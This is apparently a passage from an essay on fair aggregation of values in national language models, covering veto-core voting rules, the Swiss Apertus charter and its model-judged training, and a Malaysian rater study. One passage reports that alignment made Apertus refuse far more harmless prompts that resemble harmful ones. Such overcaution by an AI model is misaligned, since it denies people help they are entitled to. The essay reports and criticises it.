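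On abortion, a method that always chooses from the proportional veto core averaged 0.0008. The Borda count averaged 0.0075, Schulze 0.0108, and plurality, where the statement with the most first places wins, 0.0865. A random choice averaged 0.0609, and plurality did worse than chance on all six topics. Schulze did worse than the veto method on every topic, but its average never went much above 0.01, so ignoring about one voter in a hundred would have removed the objection. This is weak evidence that the Habermas machine treats minorities badly in practice, and the case for replacing Schulze depends more on the veto method's guarantee than on these results.

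The researchers also asked a language model to write its own compromise. It did well with a mixed electorate, averaging 0.0030 on abortion when given the 20 voters' rankings. With only conservative voters, its average rose to 0.1980, slightly worse than a random choice, while the veto method stayed at 0.0013. Giving the model descriptions of the voters lowered its average to 0.1065. This is probably the most useful result for a national model, because a government that adapts a foreign model might be tempted to ask it for a fair compromise between communities the model has little information about. The voters were simulated, so results with real members of such communities could differ.

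### How these vetoes differ from a political veto

Lijphart's mutual veto gives a named community the same blocking power whatever its size. Under Moulin's rule, larger groups get more vetoes, so the majority has the most. The coast can block its two least favourite drafts but would need allies to block a third. Topics such as worship or family law get no special protection either. Consociationalists would consider this too little protection for a community that fears for its survival. But the panel can't deadlock, because Moulin proved that at least one option always survives the vetoes.

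The rule also doesn't need a list of communities. Any people who rank the same drafts low can combine their vetoes, whether or not they share a religion or a language. If ten women from all three blocs objected to G, H, I and F in the same way, they could block all four. People like Bosnia's "Others" would have the same power as anyone else, and nobody would have to declare an ethnic identity to get it. The developer still has to make sure the panel includes enough hill people, which is hard without asking people which community they belong to.

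### Tying vetoes to approval

A ranking shows which drafts people like least, but not whether they find them acceptable. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) show that Moulin's rule can therefore produce very bad results. In one of their examples, nearly everyone approves of nearly every option, but the rule eliminates all except one that nobody approves of. They also ask a slightly different question, what a society should permit, so their rules can accept several options or none. That suits a developer deciding which answers a model may give.

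In their basic version, people who approve of an option can't help block it. On the panel, five majority members agree to F, which leaves seven to oppose it. Those seven are 35 per cent of the panel, so they can block F only if they all prefer more than 65 per cent of the drafts to it. They prefer only 50 per cent, so they can't block F, and it joins D and E.

This version can let through options with hardly any support. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend the *approval-weighted veto core*, which divides the number of objectors by the number of people who approve of the option, instead of by the whole panel. F has 7 objectors and 13 supporters, and 7/13 is 54 per cent, so the objectors can block F if they prefer more than 46 per cent of the drafts to it. They do, so they block F again. Under this rule, a coalition of *s* people among *n* can always block a share *s*/(*n* − *s*) of the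 options. The three hill members can therefore block 18 per cent instead of 15, and the five coastal members 33 per cent instead of 25. A coalition of nine can block 82 per cent, and no option passes without the approval of at least half the panel.

The researchers tested these rules on several datasets, including one in which people ranked four AI answers to each of 319 ethical prompts and could mark answers as unacceptable. In 50 cases, a rule that permitted every answer approved by at least half the people let through at least one that a minority should have been able to block. In 52 cases, the basic minority-protecting rule let through an answer that fewer than half approved of. The approval-weighted rule made neither mistake. Because real people judged real AI answers, this result is more relevant to a national model than the one from simulated votes on abortion.

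### How much power should the majority have?

Moulin's rule gives all ten drafts equal weight in determining what a coalition can block. In *k-Approval Veto* (2025), Kızılkaya and Kempe make popular options harder to block by weighting each option by how many voters rank it among their top *k*. If *k* is 1, only first choices count, and if *k* equals the number of options, the result is Moulin's rule. On the panel, the coast can't block A when *k* is 1 or 2, but it can when *k* is 3 or more.

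In *Regularizing the Veto Core*, Rossi (2026) describes *k* as controlling the trade-off between majority power and minority protection. Researchers measure part of this trade-off by treating voters and options as points in space, where a greater distance from the winner means a worse result for the voter. When *k* is 1, the voters' total distance from the winner is never more than three times their total distance from the best option. Under Moulin's rule, it can reach 2*m* − 1 times that distance with *m* drafts, or 19 times with ten. These are worst cases, and someone who thinks a few people's strong objections should outweigh a larger total benefit won't find them decisive.

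Rossi's own contribution fixes a flaw that appears when *k* is 1, the setting that most favors the majority. Two options can then tie even though every voter prefers the same one. Adding a tiny weight to every option prevents this without making the worst case any worse. Moulin's rule never had the flaw, so a developer who wants strong minority protection gains little from the fix. The choice of *k* is political, and a majority that controlled the panel's rules would have a reason to set it low.

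### Strategic voting

People can sometimes do better by voting dishonestly. Suppose the majority members know how the others will vote and want D, not E. They rank E last and move H, the draft they really like least, up to fifth place. They can now block E alone. They can no longer block H alone, but they can block it with the hill bloc, because both groups prefer A, B and D to H. D is then the only survivor. *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020), by Ianovski and Kondratev, shows that a computer can efficiently find such dishonest rankings for a voter who judges the set of survivors by its worst member. Dong and colleagues assume that everyone votes honestly and leave strategic voting for later work.

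Rules based on scores are easier to exploit. Under the worst-off rule, the three hill members could give J 100 and everything else zero. J would then win, because its lowest score would be the majority's 40 and every other draft's would be zero. Under the Polis formula, the hill members could try something similar by agreeing only with J, but E would narrowly beat it, 0.16 to 0.15. Moulin's rule gives them one veto however they vote, so they can't force J on the other 17.

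### Very small groups

With *n* voters and *m* options, a group needs more than *n*/*m* members to block an option on its own. *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) uses the same threshold when it states that no option survives if more than *n*/*m* voters rank it last. With 20 people and ten drafts, a group needs at least three members. If the panel matched the country's population exactly, the majority would have 14 members and six vetoes, the coast four members and one veto, and the hill community two members and no veto.

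Adding an eleventh draft would give the two hill members a veto, so a developer can help small groups by offering more options. Reserving extra seats for these groups also helps.

Small groups also lose power when they disagree among themselves. If two of the five coastal members liked equal shares, the other three could still block A but not B. In *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025), Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong show why Moulin's rule can't simply drop the requirement that a coalition's members prefer the same options. Without that requirement, two people who rank three options in opposite orders would block all three.

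### Clauses that everyone accepts because they are vague

All 20 members agree to E, "be fair to everyone and respect tradition", because each can read it their own way. It wins under the Polis formula and survives Moulin's rule. Dong and colleagues' strictest rule, which rejects everything else once an option has unanimous approval, would leave E as the only clause. E has the same problem as a charter that says only "equality", because the judges would have to decide what it means for the daughter.

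Systems that write common-ground statements can produce vague ones. In a sample output from *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025), a general-purpose model that Blair and Larson prompted to act like the Habermas machine calls the idea that democracy is in a golden age "complex and contentious". The original machine gave a definite, pessimistic answer. Tessler and colleagues' statements were also informative, but according to the essay on their machine, larger groups might get "short, bland statements".

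*Agora* (2026), a system that teaches people to find consensus, rates a statement's quality separately from its support, so a popular statement such as "the wage should be fair" can still score low. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) suggests a more direct check. It begins with two raters who apply two policies to the same four cases. They agree on every case under one policy and on none under the other.

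Before it votes, a drafting panel could likewise have members of each bloc use a draft to judge several answers to the daughter, and send back any draft that led them to opposite verdicts. Draft E would almost certainly fail. Draft D would probably pass, since people can check whether an answer mentions the statute, the custom and the objections, though they might still argue about which objections to include.

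## Switzerland: the charter behind Apertus

Switzerland already has a national model with a published charter. Researchers wrote the charter, and the country's communities did not negotiate it, even though Switzerland has four national languages and Lijphart drew on it when he first described power-sharing. A Chinese language model applied the charter in training, and 163 residents said in a survey how far they agreed with it.

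The model is called Apertus, Latin for "open". ETH Zurich, EPFL in Lausanne and CSCS, the national supercomputing centre in Lugano, lead the project, and the Swiss Confederation funds it (USI, *Apertus*, 2025). The three institutions released the first version in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The training text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40 per cent of it is not in English (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, 2025). The team also built 46,923 training examples for Romansh, which has only about 60,000 speakers. Unusually, it published the training data, the code and the instructions it gave to other models, so outsiders can check most of what follows.

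### Sorting ordinary prompts from controversial ones

Ready-made preference data and reward models mostly reward qualities like correctness and helpfulness. That works for algebra questions, but Hernández-Cano and colleagues argue that such data doesn't account for the values of a particular population. They therefore separated the controversial training prompts from the rest and used the charter to score answers only for the controversial ones.

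Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, sorted the prompts by scoring each from 0 to 3 for how much a good answer depends on ideology. For example, "What is the capital of France?" is a 0, while a question about whether parents may withdraw children from parts of the curriculum is a 3. The instructions list family structures, religious morality and equality versus hierarchy as signs of a sensitive question, so the daughter's inheritance request would almost certainly count as controversial. The teacher's request is less certain to, because a classifier could easily misclassify a lesson on the country's founding as a factual task.

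To check the sorting, volunteers from ETH Zurich and EPFL, the two institutions building the model, supplied 800 labels. The classifier matched these labels 73 per cent of the time. The volunteers were unanimous on only 52 per cent of the prompts, and pairs of volunteers agreed 66 per cent of the time. People from other backgrounds might have found different questions sensitive.

After adding prompts from two other datasets, the team had 380,537 ordinary prompts and 72,698 controversial ones. The controversial set mixes two different problems. One published example asks how the war between Russia and Ukraine can end, which people with different values will answer differently. Another asks for help flooding online forums with misleading health information about vaccines. A model can learn to refuse this harmful request without learning anything about how to treat communities that disagree.

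For the ordinary prompts, the team scored candidate answers with an existing reward model built on Meta's Llama. One candidate for each prompt came from a Qwen model playing a persona based on the charter. But if the classifier missed a value-laden prompt, the reward model scored the answers without reference to the charter.

### What the charter asks for

Version 1.0 of the Swiss AI Charter dates from August 2025 and is a little over two pages long. It has 11 articles, each with three to nine clauses. The team wanted it to reflect Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building, federalism and respect for cultural diversity. Much of it would suit a chatbot in any country, such as the clauses on accuracy, refusing dangerous requests and admitting to being an AI. Articles 3, 5 and 7 deal most directly with disagreement between communities.

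*Article 3* is about respect. The model should favour no culture and accept that several world-views are legitimate (3.1), criticise ideas rather than people (3.2), and recognise legitimate differences in values (3.3). It should accommodate the daughter's language (3.5) and use plainer words if she asks (3.6). It should adapt its tone and even its substance to the audience (3.4), so a coastal woman and a majority woman might get different answers to the same question, which a civic integrationist would reject. It should avoid taking sides "too soon" (3.7), though the charter doesn't define "too soon". It should distinguish defending fundamental rights from taking contested partisan positions (3.8), and it should prefer compromises that preserve everyone's dignity (3.9).

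*Article 5* covers conflicts between values. The model should tell the daughter openly that equality and custom conflict here (5.1) and explain how any compromise balances them (5.2). It should avoid known harms before it pursues uncertain benefits (5.3) and be wary of irreversible steps (5.4). It should choose the least invasive option that still achieves "essential objectives" (5.5), though somebody still has to decide whether the essential objective is an equal share or a peaceful family. It should preserve as much as possible of whichever principle gives way (5.6). It should not pretend that she has only two choices (5.7), and it should value open reasoning as much as the outcome (5.8). The model might therefore suggest that she ask her brother for a larger share before she considers going to court.

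*Article 7* is about group decisions. It was probably written for public debate, but a family dividing an estate is also a group. The model should seek consensus instead of winner-take-all outcomes (7.1) and put good relationships above winning an argument (7.2). It should inform people's deliberation without replacing democratic processes (7.3), keep facts apart from advocacy (7.4), prefer local solutions (7.5) and favour gradual change (7.6). It should integrate different viewpoints fairly (7.7) and help people who disagree engage with each other (7.8). Consensus is a poor standard for the daughter if her parents, uncles and brother all accept the custom, because the custom then stays in place until they all agree to give it up.

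Several clauses support opposite answers, depending on how one reads them:

| Clause | Reading that favours the custom | Reading that favours the daughter |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 Recognise legitimate differences in values | Unequal shares are one such difference | A rule that gives women less is not legitimate |
| 3.8 Separate fundamental rights from partisan positions | Inheritance shares are a contested political question | Equal treatment of women is a fundamental right |
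| 5.3 Avoid known harms first | The harm is a rift in the family | The harm is the money she loses |
| 5.4 Be wary of irreversible steps | Her family may never forgive a lawsuit | She may be unable to reopen the estate once the family has divided it |
| 7.5 Prefer local solutions | The family or the coastal elders should decide | The most appropriate authority is a court |
| 7.6 Favour gradual change | The custom should change slowly, even if that is too late for her | One family that divides its estate equally is a small step |

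Clause 4.1 also supports her request, since it lists discrimination among the threats the model should protect people against. Under clause 6.3, however, the model should offer background knowledge on legal questions instead of advice on a specific case. The charter puts human safety above abstract considerations but otherwise hardly ranks its principles. A fair judge could therefore give a high score to a polite answer telling the daughter that communities differ and that she should talk to her family, or to an equally polite one telling her that the custom discriminates against her.

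Switzerland has faced this conflict. In 1990, the men of the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden voted against letting women vote in cantonal matters, and the Federal Supreme Court overruled them later that year. Clauses 7.5 and 7.6 of the charter would have supported leaving the matter to the canton, while clause 3.8 would have supported the court's ruling.

### From the charter to a training signal

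The charter entered the first Apertus mainly in three places. The developers included 226 question-and-answer examples based on it among roughly four million examples for the model to imitate. They put a summary of it in the recommended system prompt. Most importantly, they used it to score answers to the controversial prompts, in four steps:

1. Five Llama and Qwen models wrote answers in character. Their instructions described either a persona from PersonaHub, a large collection of invented people, or one based on the charter. Apertus itself wrote ten more answers to each prompt.
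2. Qwen3-32B, as judge model, received the full charter, the prompt and one answer. It had to rate the answer from 1 to 9 without explanation. The developers averaged the nine possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each, so a judge split evenly between 6 and 7 produced a score of 6.5.
3. The judge then compared the five highest-scoring answers in pairs to rank them more precisely.
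4. The developers trained Apertus on these scores with an algorithm called Quantile Reward Policy Optimization, or QRPO.

The personas add variety, but the developers drew them from a general pool of 200,000, not from Switzerland's language regions or religions. The personas also only supply candidate answers. Even if one defends the brother's larger share well, Apertus learns to answer that way only if the judge ranks the answer highly.

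QRPO replaces the judge's score with the answer's rank among the answers the model would otherwise have given:

$$R_q(x,y) = \Pr_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x,y') \le R(x,y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer being evaluated, $R$ is the judge's score, and $y'$ is an answer the model gives to the same prompt before this stage of training. The developers estimated the probability from ten of Apertus's own answers.

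Suppose the judge scores Apertus's ten answers to the daughter at 4.1, 4.8, 5.2, 5.5, 5.9, 6.3, 6.4, 6.8, 7.1 and 7.6. A new answer that advises her to talk to her family scores 6.5. Seven of the ten score no higher, so its quantile reward is 0.7. Another new answer, which adds that the custom discriminates against her, scores 6.9 and gets a reward of 0.8.

Using ranks has a clear advantage, because it doesn't matter whether the judge is generous or strict on a topic. But it discards information. An answer that scored 7.7 and one that scored 9 would both get a quantile reward of 1. And if all ten of Apertus's answers ignored the daughter's interests, a new answer could get a reward of 1 by being only slightly less bad.

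Small differences in rank can have large effects. If training fits the target exactly, the new probability of an answer is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R_q(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty for straying from the earlier model. The developers' setting works out at about 0.03 for an answer of average length. If the two new answers start out equally likely, the one that mentions discrimination ends up $e^{0.1/0.03}$, or about 28, times as likely as the other. Real training stops short of this. Still, the example shows how a gap of 0.4 points in the judge's reading of an ambiguous clause could largely settle what the daughter hears.

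### A foreign judge for Swiss values

As well as judging the answers, Qwen3-32B chose which prompts were controversial and wrote some of the answers itself. It also wrote the test that the team used to check its scoring.

For that test, it took a good answer and made it worse step by step, and the team checked whether the scores fell accordingly. Its instructions suggested adding wrong dates, contradictory arguments and spelling mistakes, and leaving parts out. A judge that passes can tell a good answer from a sloppy one. But the test provides little evidence of whether the judge would apply clause 3.8 as a Swiss reader would, because two well-written answers can take opposite sides on inheritance.

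The choice of judge is in tension with the project's own aims. In *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, a talk to Swiss open-source supporters, Apertus co-lead Schlag (2026) warned that whoever trains a model decides its values and refusals. He also listed model behaviour "authored by few behind closed doors" among the industry's untrustworthy practices. Yet Apertus learned its behaviour from open-weight models that judged its answers, "without direct human feedback", as he put it.

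Anyone can read the Apertus charter and the judge's instructions. The developers could also run Qwen on their own computers, so Alibaba could not change the scores or see the prompts. The remaining risk is that the judge's own values fill the gaps in the charter. Earlier research found that reward models inherit values from the models they are built on, and that models differ in how readily they accept limits on rights. Neither finding shows that Qwen3-32B misapplied the Swiss charter. The risk is probably small for a specific clause, such as the one that requires the model to identify itself as an AI, and largest for clauses like those in the table above.

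The team could easily test this by having a judge from another country score the same answers and looking at the prompts where the two rankings differ most. If those prompts were mainly about family, religion and national history, Swiss people should decide how to rank the answers.

### What 163 residents agreed to

Hernández-Cano and colleagues recruited 163 Swiss residents through the online service Prolific and a research lab at ETH Zurich. Respondents read each article in full and said whether chatbots should follow it, on a five-point scale from "always/definitely yes" to "always/definitely not". The results exclude the about 12 per cent of respondents who failed an attention check.

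| Article | Agreement without neutral answers | Agreement among all answers | Importance in a separate ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Response quality | 99.4% | 93.0% | |
| 2. Knowledge and reasoning | 99.4% | 96.8% | Highest |
| 3. Respectful communication | 95.4% | 91.4% | |
| 4. Preventing harm | 98.9% | 97.8% | High |
| 5. Resolving value conflicts | 97.5% | 92.5% | Low |
| 6. Professional boundaries | 92.6% | 88.1% | |
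| 7. Collective decision-making | 94.9% | 87.5% | Low |
| 8. Autonomy and personal boundaries | 96.4% | 90.7% | |
| 9. Long-term orientation | 93.6% | 86.0% | Low |
| 10. Human agency | 96.7% | 91.3% | High |
| 11. AI identity and limits | 95.8% | 88.5% | |

The researchers report average agreement of 97.3 per cent when neutral answers are excluded, although the eleven rates they list average 96.4 per cent. With neutral answers included, the average is about 91 per cent. They conclude that the charter captures shared Swiss values.

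The survey shows that few respondents reject any article outright. If 40 per cent had opposed Article 7, the team would have needed to rewrite it. But the stronger conclusion doesn't follow. Respondents gave one answer for each article, so someone who likes consensus but dislikes gradual change couldn't judge them separately. They saw no rival principles or example answers. Nearly everyone can agree to "be fair to everyone and respect tradition", and many of the charter's clauses are almost as easy to accept. The survey also had no comparison group from another country, so it can't show that the values are particularly Swiss.

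The ranking task is more informative because it forced people to choose. They ranked verified facts and sound reasoning far above everything else. They also put preventing harm and human control near the top, and value conflicts and collective decisions near the bottom. These last two articles matter most in a plural society, and the one on collective decisions contains the charter's most recognisably Swiss ideas. People may have seen them as rules for rare situations, so a low rank doesn't mean they would accept a model that handled those situations badly. Still, the survey gives little support to a judge that puts consensus ahead of the daughter's legal position.

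The published results are totals for the whole sample, with no breakdown by language region or religion. A breakdown would have been of little use, because a random sample of 163 Swiss residents would include about one Romansh speaker. Agreement of 95 per cent could therefore hide the opposition of an entire small community.

A better survey would recruit a few hundred people from each language region and from the main religious minorities. It would show them pairs of answers to questions like the daughter's and ask which answer follows the charter. If French-speaking and German-speaking respondents chose differently, the developers would know which clauses need rewriting, and they could compare the judge's choices with those of both groups.

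### Consensus in the text, not in the drafting

None of Lijphart's four devices (a grand coalition, autonomy for each community, proportionality and a mutual veto) had a formal place in the making of the charter. The leading institutions are in the German-, French- and Italian-speaking parts of the country, but they took part as research centres, not as delegates of their regions. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe no role for cantons, religious bodies or language organisations in the drafting. The cantons did contribute to SwitzerlandQA, a multiple-choice test of knowledge about Switzerland, after the team asked their culture departments for material.

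The charter's language of power-sharing applies to the model's conversations. Clause 7.1 covers how Apertus should treat people who disagree, not who must approve a clause before it takes effect. Clause 7.5 favours local solutions, but one central team wrote the principles for all 26 cantons. Swiss respondents could only rate a finished text, so they had less influence than the Americans in the Collective Constitutional AI project, who proposed the statements for their charter themselves.

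The result is closest in structure to civic integration, with one charter for everybody based on constitutional values. A defender could argue that this suits Switzerland because its language communities may not disagree much about how a chatbot should behave. If so, vetoes and separate chapters would create divisions for no benefit. That is plausible, but the survey can't confirm it without results for each community.

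Openness gives communities some autonomy. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) points out that an organisation that disagrees with a principle can see what to change and retrain the model. For the smaller version of Apertus 1.5, the stage that teaches the charter took two hours on 128 processors. A canton or a Romansh association could probably afford that, though it would also need engineers with the right skills. But a community's own version only helps the people who use it. Anyone who opens the standard chatbot still gets the central team's charter, which no community can block.

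### Apertus 1.5

The makers released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026 (CSCS, 2026). It can interpret images and sound and has an optional mode for longer reasoning. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the canton of Ticino already uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents. That use raises few questions about values, but the team also wants the model to serve public administration more widely.

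Xu and colleagues changed the alignment method considerably, dropping QRPO and the separate treatment of controversial prompts. They first trained both model sizes with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. For the smaller model, a newer Qwen model chose the pairs by helpfulness alone. For the larger one, the researchers added an earlier round that also used scores for truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following.

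The smaller model then went through a short charter stage. Apertus wrote answers, and the Qwen model used the charter to write feedback on how to improve each one. The researchers measured how likely Apertus would be to choose each word of its answer if given the feedback. They then trained it towards those probabilities without the feedback, so that it would learn to follow the advice unprompted.

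They trained this stage on 8,354 safety prompts, which had worked better than three alternatives. One alternative was PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversies that the team had used for the first version. The choice is reasonable because the score they were trying to raise covers the whole charter. But safety prompts mostly train a model to refuse harmful requests, and they probably give it less practice with Articles 5 and 7 than PRISM did.

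The researchers skipped the charter stage for the larger model because it seemed to harm the model's mathematical ability in early tests. After the release, they traced the harm to a mismatch in how two stages split text into pieces. With the mismatch fixed, the charter stage raised the larger model's charter score by only 2.4 per cent.

| Charter-alignment score | Before DPO | After DPO | After the charter stage |
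|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5, 8 billion parameters | 34.3 | 56.8 | 66.7 |
| Apertus 1.5, 70 billion parameters | 50.9 | 72.2 | not in the released model |

Most of the smaller model's improvement came from training for helpfulness, before it was trained on the charter. The larger model scored higher without charter training than the smaller one did with it. The score therefore seems to measure mainly whether a model is a good general assistant, which makes sense because most of the charter's articles are about good assistance. A model could score well and still handle the daughter's request in a way that few Swiss people would accept.

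The researchers also tested a version in which Apertus, rather than Qwen, criticised its answers. This version followed the charter better, with a win rate of 73.2 per cent compared with 67.4 per cent with Qwen's feedback. But it lost about 3 per cent on mathematics, so they chose Qwen. A government that cared most about local control over values might have chosen Apertus, although Apertus had learned from Llama and Qwen and so wasn't a purely Swiss judge either.

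Alignment also made both models much more cautious. On prompts that resemble harmful ones, the smaller model's refusal rate rose from 3.6 to 81.5 per cent, and the larger model's from 2.9 to 67.6 per cent. Models should refuse some of these prompts, so not every refusal is a mistake. But the man from the hill community might well mention that his relatives have threatened him over his marriage, and an overcautious model could refuse to help him.

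Users of both model sizes still get the charter through the system prompt, but in a shortened form. The prompt that LM Studio, an app for running models on one's own computer, supplies with Apertus 1.5 keeps the instructions to seek consensus and favour gradual change. It reduces subsidiarity to deferring to "appropriate levels of expertise", without the charter's preference for local solutions. It also omits the distinction between fundamental rights and partisan positions, and the mention of discrimination, which are the two passages that would most clearly have allowed the model to take the daughter's side.

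In 2025 the Swiss AI Initiative, which runs the project, planned to let other institutions and communities help revise the charter through a "democratized process". This does not appear to have happened. In May 2026 Schlag still described the charter as "our current view" of how AI models should behave, and his plans for Apertus 2.0 covered size, new media and efficiency. Xu and colleagues used the first release's charter to train version 1.5. The outreach they list includes workshops, hackathons and meetings with companies, but no public work on the charter.

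No one seems to have published an independent test of how Apertus answers questions that divide Swiss people. Fifteen outside organisations examined version 1.5 before its release, but they were checking whether it was ready to deploy. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype* (2026) quotes a company whose internal tests found Apertus particularly good at translation and multilingual conversation. SwitzerlandQA covers Swiss history and political life, but every question has one correct answer. The larger Apertus 1.5 scored 69.8 per cent on that test, behind Google's Gemma 4 at 77.8 per cent.

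Because the model is open, outside researchers could run the missing test without the developers' permission. They could ask Apertus, in all four national languages, about the ban on new minarets that Swiss voters approved in 2009. Muslim and non-Muslim readers from each language region could rate the answers for accuracy and fairness, and the researchers could publish each group's ratings separately.

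## Malaysia: what is lost when feedback becomes one score

The makers of Apertus trained it on a judge model's scores, so the training data did not include disagreements among Swiss people. The more traditional method is to collect ratings from people and turn them into a score. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) use Malaysia as an example to study what happens to people's judgments in a plural society when their ratings are turned into a score.

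The usual official categories are Malay, Chinese, Indian and Other. "Other" covers many indigenous communities, including those of Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo. Another category, Bumiputera ("sons of the soil"), combines Malays with the indigenous peoples. Its members receive advantages in areas such as university admission and government jobs.

The constitution makes Islam the religion of the federation and lets people practise other religions in peace. Muslims follow Islamic law on marriage and inheritance, while civil law covers most other people. The legal answers to two of the three test requests therefore depend on religion. A Muslim daughter normally inherits half her brother's share, as the coastal daughter does, and a non-Muslim who wants to marry a Muslim normally has to convert first. A national model can't answer either request properly without asking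 about religion.

Young Malaysians disagree about the Bumiputera privileges. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Merdeka Center, a polling organisation, in which 49 per cent supported the privileges and 48 per cent preferred equal treatment regardless of race and religion. Among Malays, 73 per cent supported the privileges. Among East Malaysians, the people of Sabah and Sarawak, 65 per cent preferred equal treatment, although many of them belong to indigenous groups that qualify for the privileges. A developer who recruited raters by the Bumiputera category alone could miss that difference.

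The choice of raters could determine which side the model takes. If respondents' opinions became training data under the formula from the first section, with a neutral starting model and $\beta = 0.1$, a model trained on the national sample would support the privileges about 1.2 times as often as it opposed them. With only the Malay respondents, the ratio would be at least 20,000 to one in favor, and with only the East Malaysians, it would be at least 490 to one against.

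### Two dates for independence

Malaya became independent from Britain in 1957. In 1963 it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. The question of when the country became independent therefore has two defensible answers, and Chua and colleagues use it to illustrate what they call preference-validity compression. If slightly more raters accept "1957", a procedure that keeps only the most accepted answer trains the model to give that date and discards "1963".

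Their formal version starts with a prompt $x$ and several candidate answers. Each rater $i$ gives an answer $y$ a value $u_i(x,y)$ of 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. The answer's score is the share of the $n$ raters who accept it:

$$A(x,y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(x,y)$$

The winner $y^*$ is the answer with the highest score. $V(x)$ is the set of answers that are valid within some legitimate cultural, historical, linguistic, regional or normative frame. Compression happens when training replaces $V(x)$ with $y^*$. The researchers prove that a single winner can't preserve a set with more than one member, which is true almost by definition. It is harder to determine how often real prompts have several valid answers.

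Nobody can observe $V(x)$ directly, so the researchers count answers that a majority of raters accept. This is an imperfect substitute for validity, because two raters out of three can accept a false statement, and an answer that only people from Sabah accept may be correct. Somebody also has to decide which frames are legitimate. Overton pluralism has the same problem, since somebody has to decide which answers are "reasonable".

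One answer to the independence question can give both dates and explain what happened on each. If raters see such an answer and prefer it, keeping only that answer loses nothing. The problem is more serious when a user wants a recommendation, such as whether to challenge a will, and the acceptable answers differ.

### What 20 people accepted

To find prompts that Malaysians might argue about, Chua and colleagues collected 692,919 snippets of discussion from the forum Lowyat.net, Reddit, Threads and YouTube podcasts. From these snippets, they identified 150 topics and built 20 personas, such as a "Moral Guardian" and a "Sovereign Advocate" concerned with states' rights. A DeepSeek model then used the topics and personas to write 371 prompts.

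Three models each wrote one answer to every prompt. DeepSeek was supposed to agree with the position in the prompt (answer A), GPT-5-Nano to disagree (B), and a Gemini model to set out both sides (C). The answers didn't always fit these roles, and on sensitive prompts all three were sometimes cautious and noncommittal. This probably raised the acceptance rate, because three cautious answers are easy to accept together.

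For each prompt, three people marked every answer as acceptable or unacceptable in the Malaysian context and wrote a short reason. They could accept all three answers or none. This is the study's best feature, because with ordinary preference data, raters have to choose between answers, so one is recorded as better even when a rater thinks both are fine.

The researchers selected 44 of 53 volunteers, and 20 remained in the final data. Nine were Chinese, five were Malay, two were Indian, and four came from indigenous groups in East Malaysia. Fifteen were women, and 15 had a university degree. The researchers don't claim this group represents the country.

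The final data covers 107 prompts and 963 ratings, of which 625 were "acceptable". For 85 prompts (79 per cent), at least two answers each had the support of two or more raters. The researchers use the term "hidden consensus" for majority-supported answers that didn't win, and conclude that majority aggregation fails to measure plural alignment.

### What chance alone would produce

The 79 per cent figure looks like strong evidence of several coexisting cultural frames. But it is almost exactly the figure that random ratings would give. Suppose each rating had the same chance of being "acceptable", whoever gave it and whatever the answer said:

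1. The chance that a rater accepts an answer is $p = 625/963 = 0.649$.
2. The chance that at least two of three raters accept it is $q = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 0.717$.
3. The chance that at least two of three answers reach that level is $3q^2(1-q) + q^3 = 0.805$.

Chance alone would therefore produce the pattern in about 86 of the 107 prompts, and the study found it in 85. The rest of the distribution is also close to what chance would produce. The split between two and three answers in the middle column follows from the published totals.

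| Answers with majority support | Prompts in the study | Prompts expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2.4 |
| One | 21 | 18.4 |
| Two | 44 | 46.7 |
| Three | 41 | 39.4 |

This doesn't mean the raters answered at random. They rejected all three answers only six times, compared with about 14 expected by chance, so they may have been inclined to find at least one they could accept. But the 79 per cent depends mainly on how often the raters accepted answers. If they had accepted half of them, chance would have produced the pattern in 50 per cent of prompts, and if they had accepted 40 per cent, in about 28 per cent.

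Chua and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They checked whether people who accepted more answers also accepted less popular ones, and found no detectable link (a correlation of −0.09). But random ratings would show no link either. If the other two raters each accept 65 per cent of answers at random, any answer that one person accepts has an 88 per cent chance of being accepted by at least one of them, however many answers the first person accepts.

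Evidence of cultural frames would have to show, for example, that Malay raters agreed more with each other than with Chinese raters about the same answers. The study couldn't test this because it assigned raters at random, not by community. If every group of three raters was equally likely, about 40 per cent of prompts would have had no Malay rater, and about half would have had none of the four indigenous raters. A prompt about Sabah's autonomy could easily have gone to three people from the peninsula.

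The researchers think 79 per cent is probably a lower bound, because outsiders may fail to recognise a valid local answer. But outsiders could also push the figure up, since people with no stake in a local dispute may find every answer acceptable.

The filtering could also have removed some of the sharpest conflicts. Participants could skip any prompt that made them uncomfortable, and the researchers dropped every prompt without three complete sets of ratings. They also dropped incoherent prompts and reported only the combined total, so readers can't tell how many of the 264 dropped prompts were about subjects that participants preferred to avoid.

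A better design would give each prompt several raters from each community, and have some of them rate the same answers again weeks later. Researchers could use the repeat ratings to measure how much of the disagreement was noise, then test whether community explained the rest. They should also test region and religion, because the survey on Bumiputera privileges suggests that ethnicity isn't the only line of division.

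### Why answer A seemed to win

Chua and colleagues also report that picking one winner changed which answers looked popular. Answer A won 57 prompts, B won 36 and C won 14. Yet A had majority support in 79 prompts, B in 80 and C in 73, and B had the most acceptances overall. By their count, picking one winner lost four out of five of C's acceptances.

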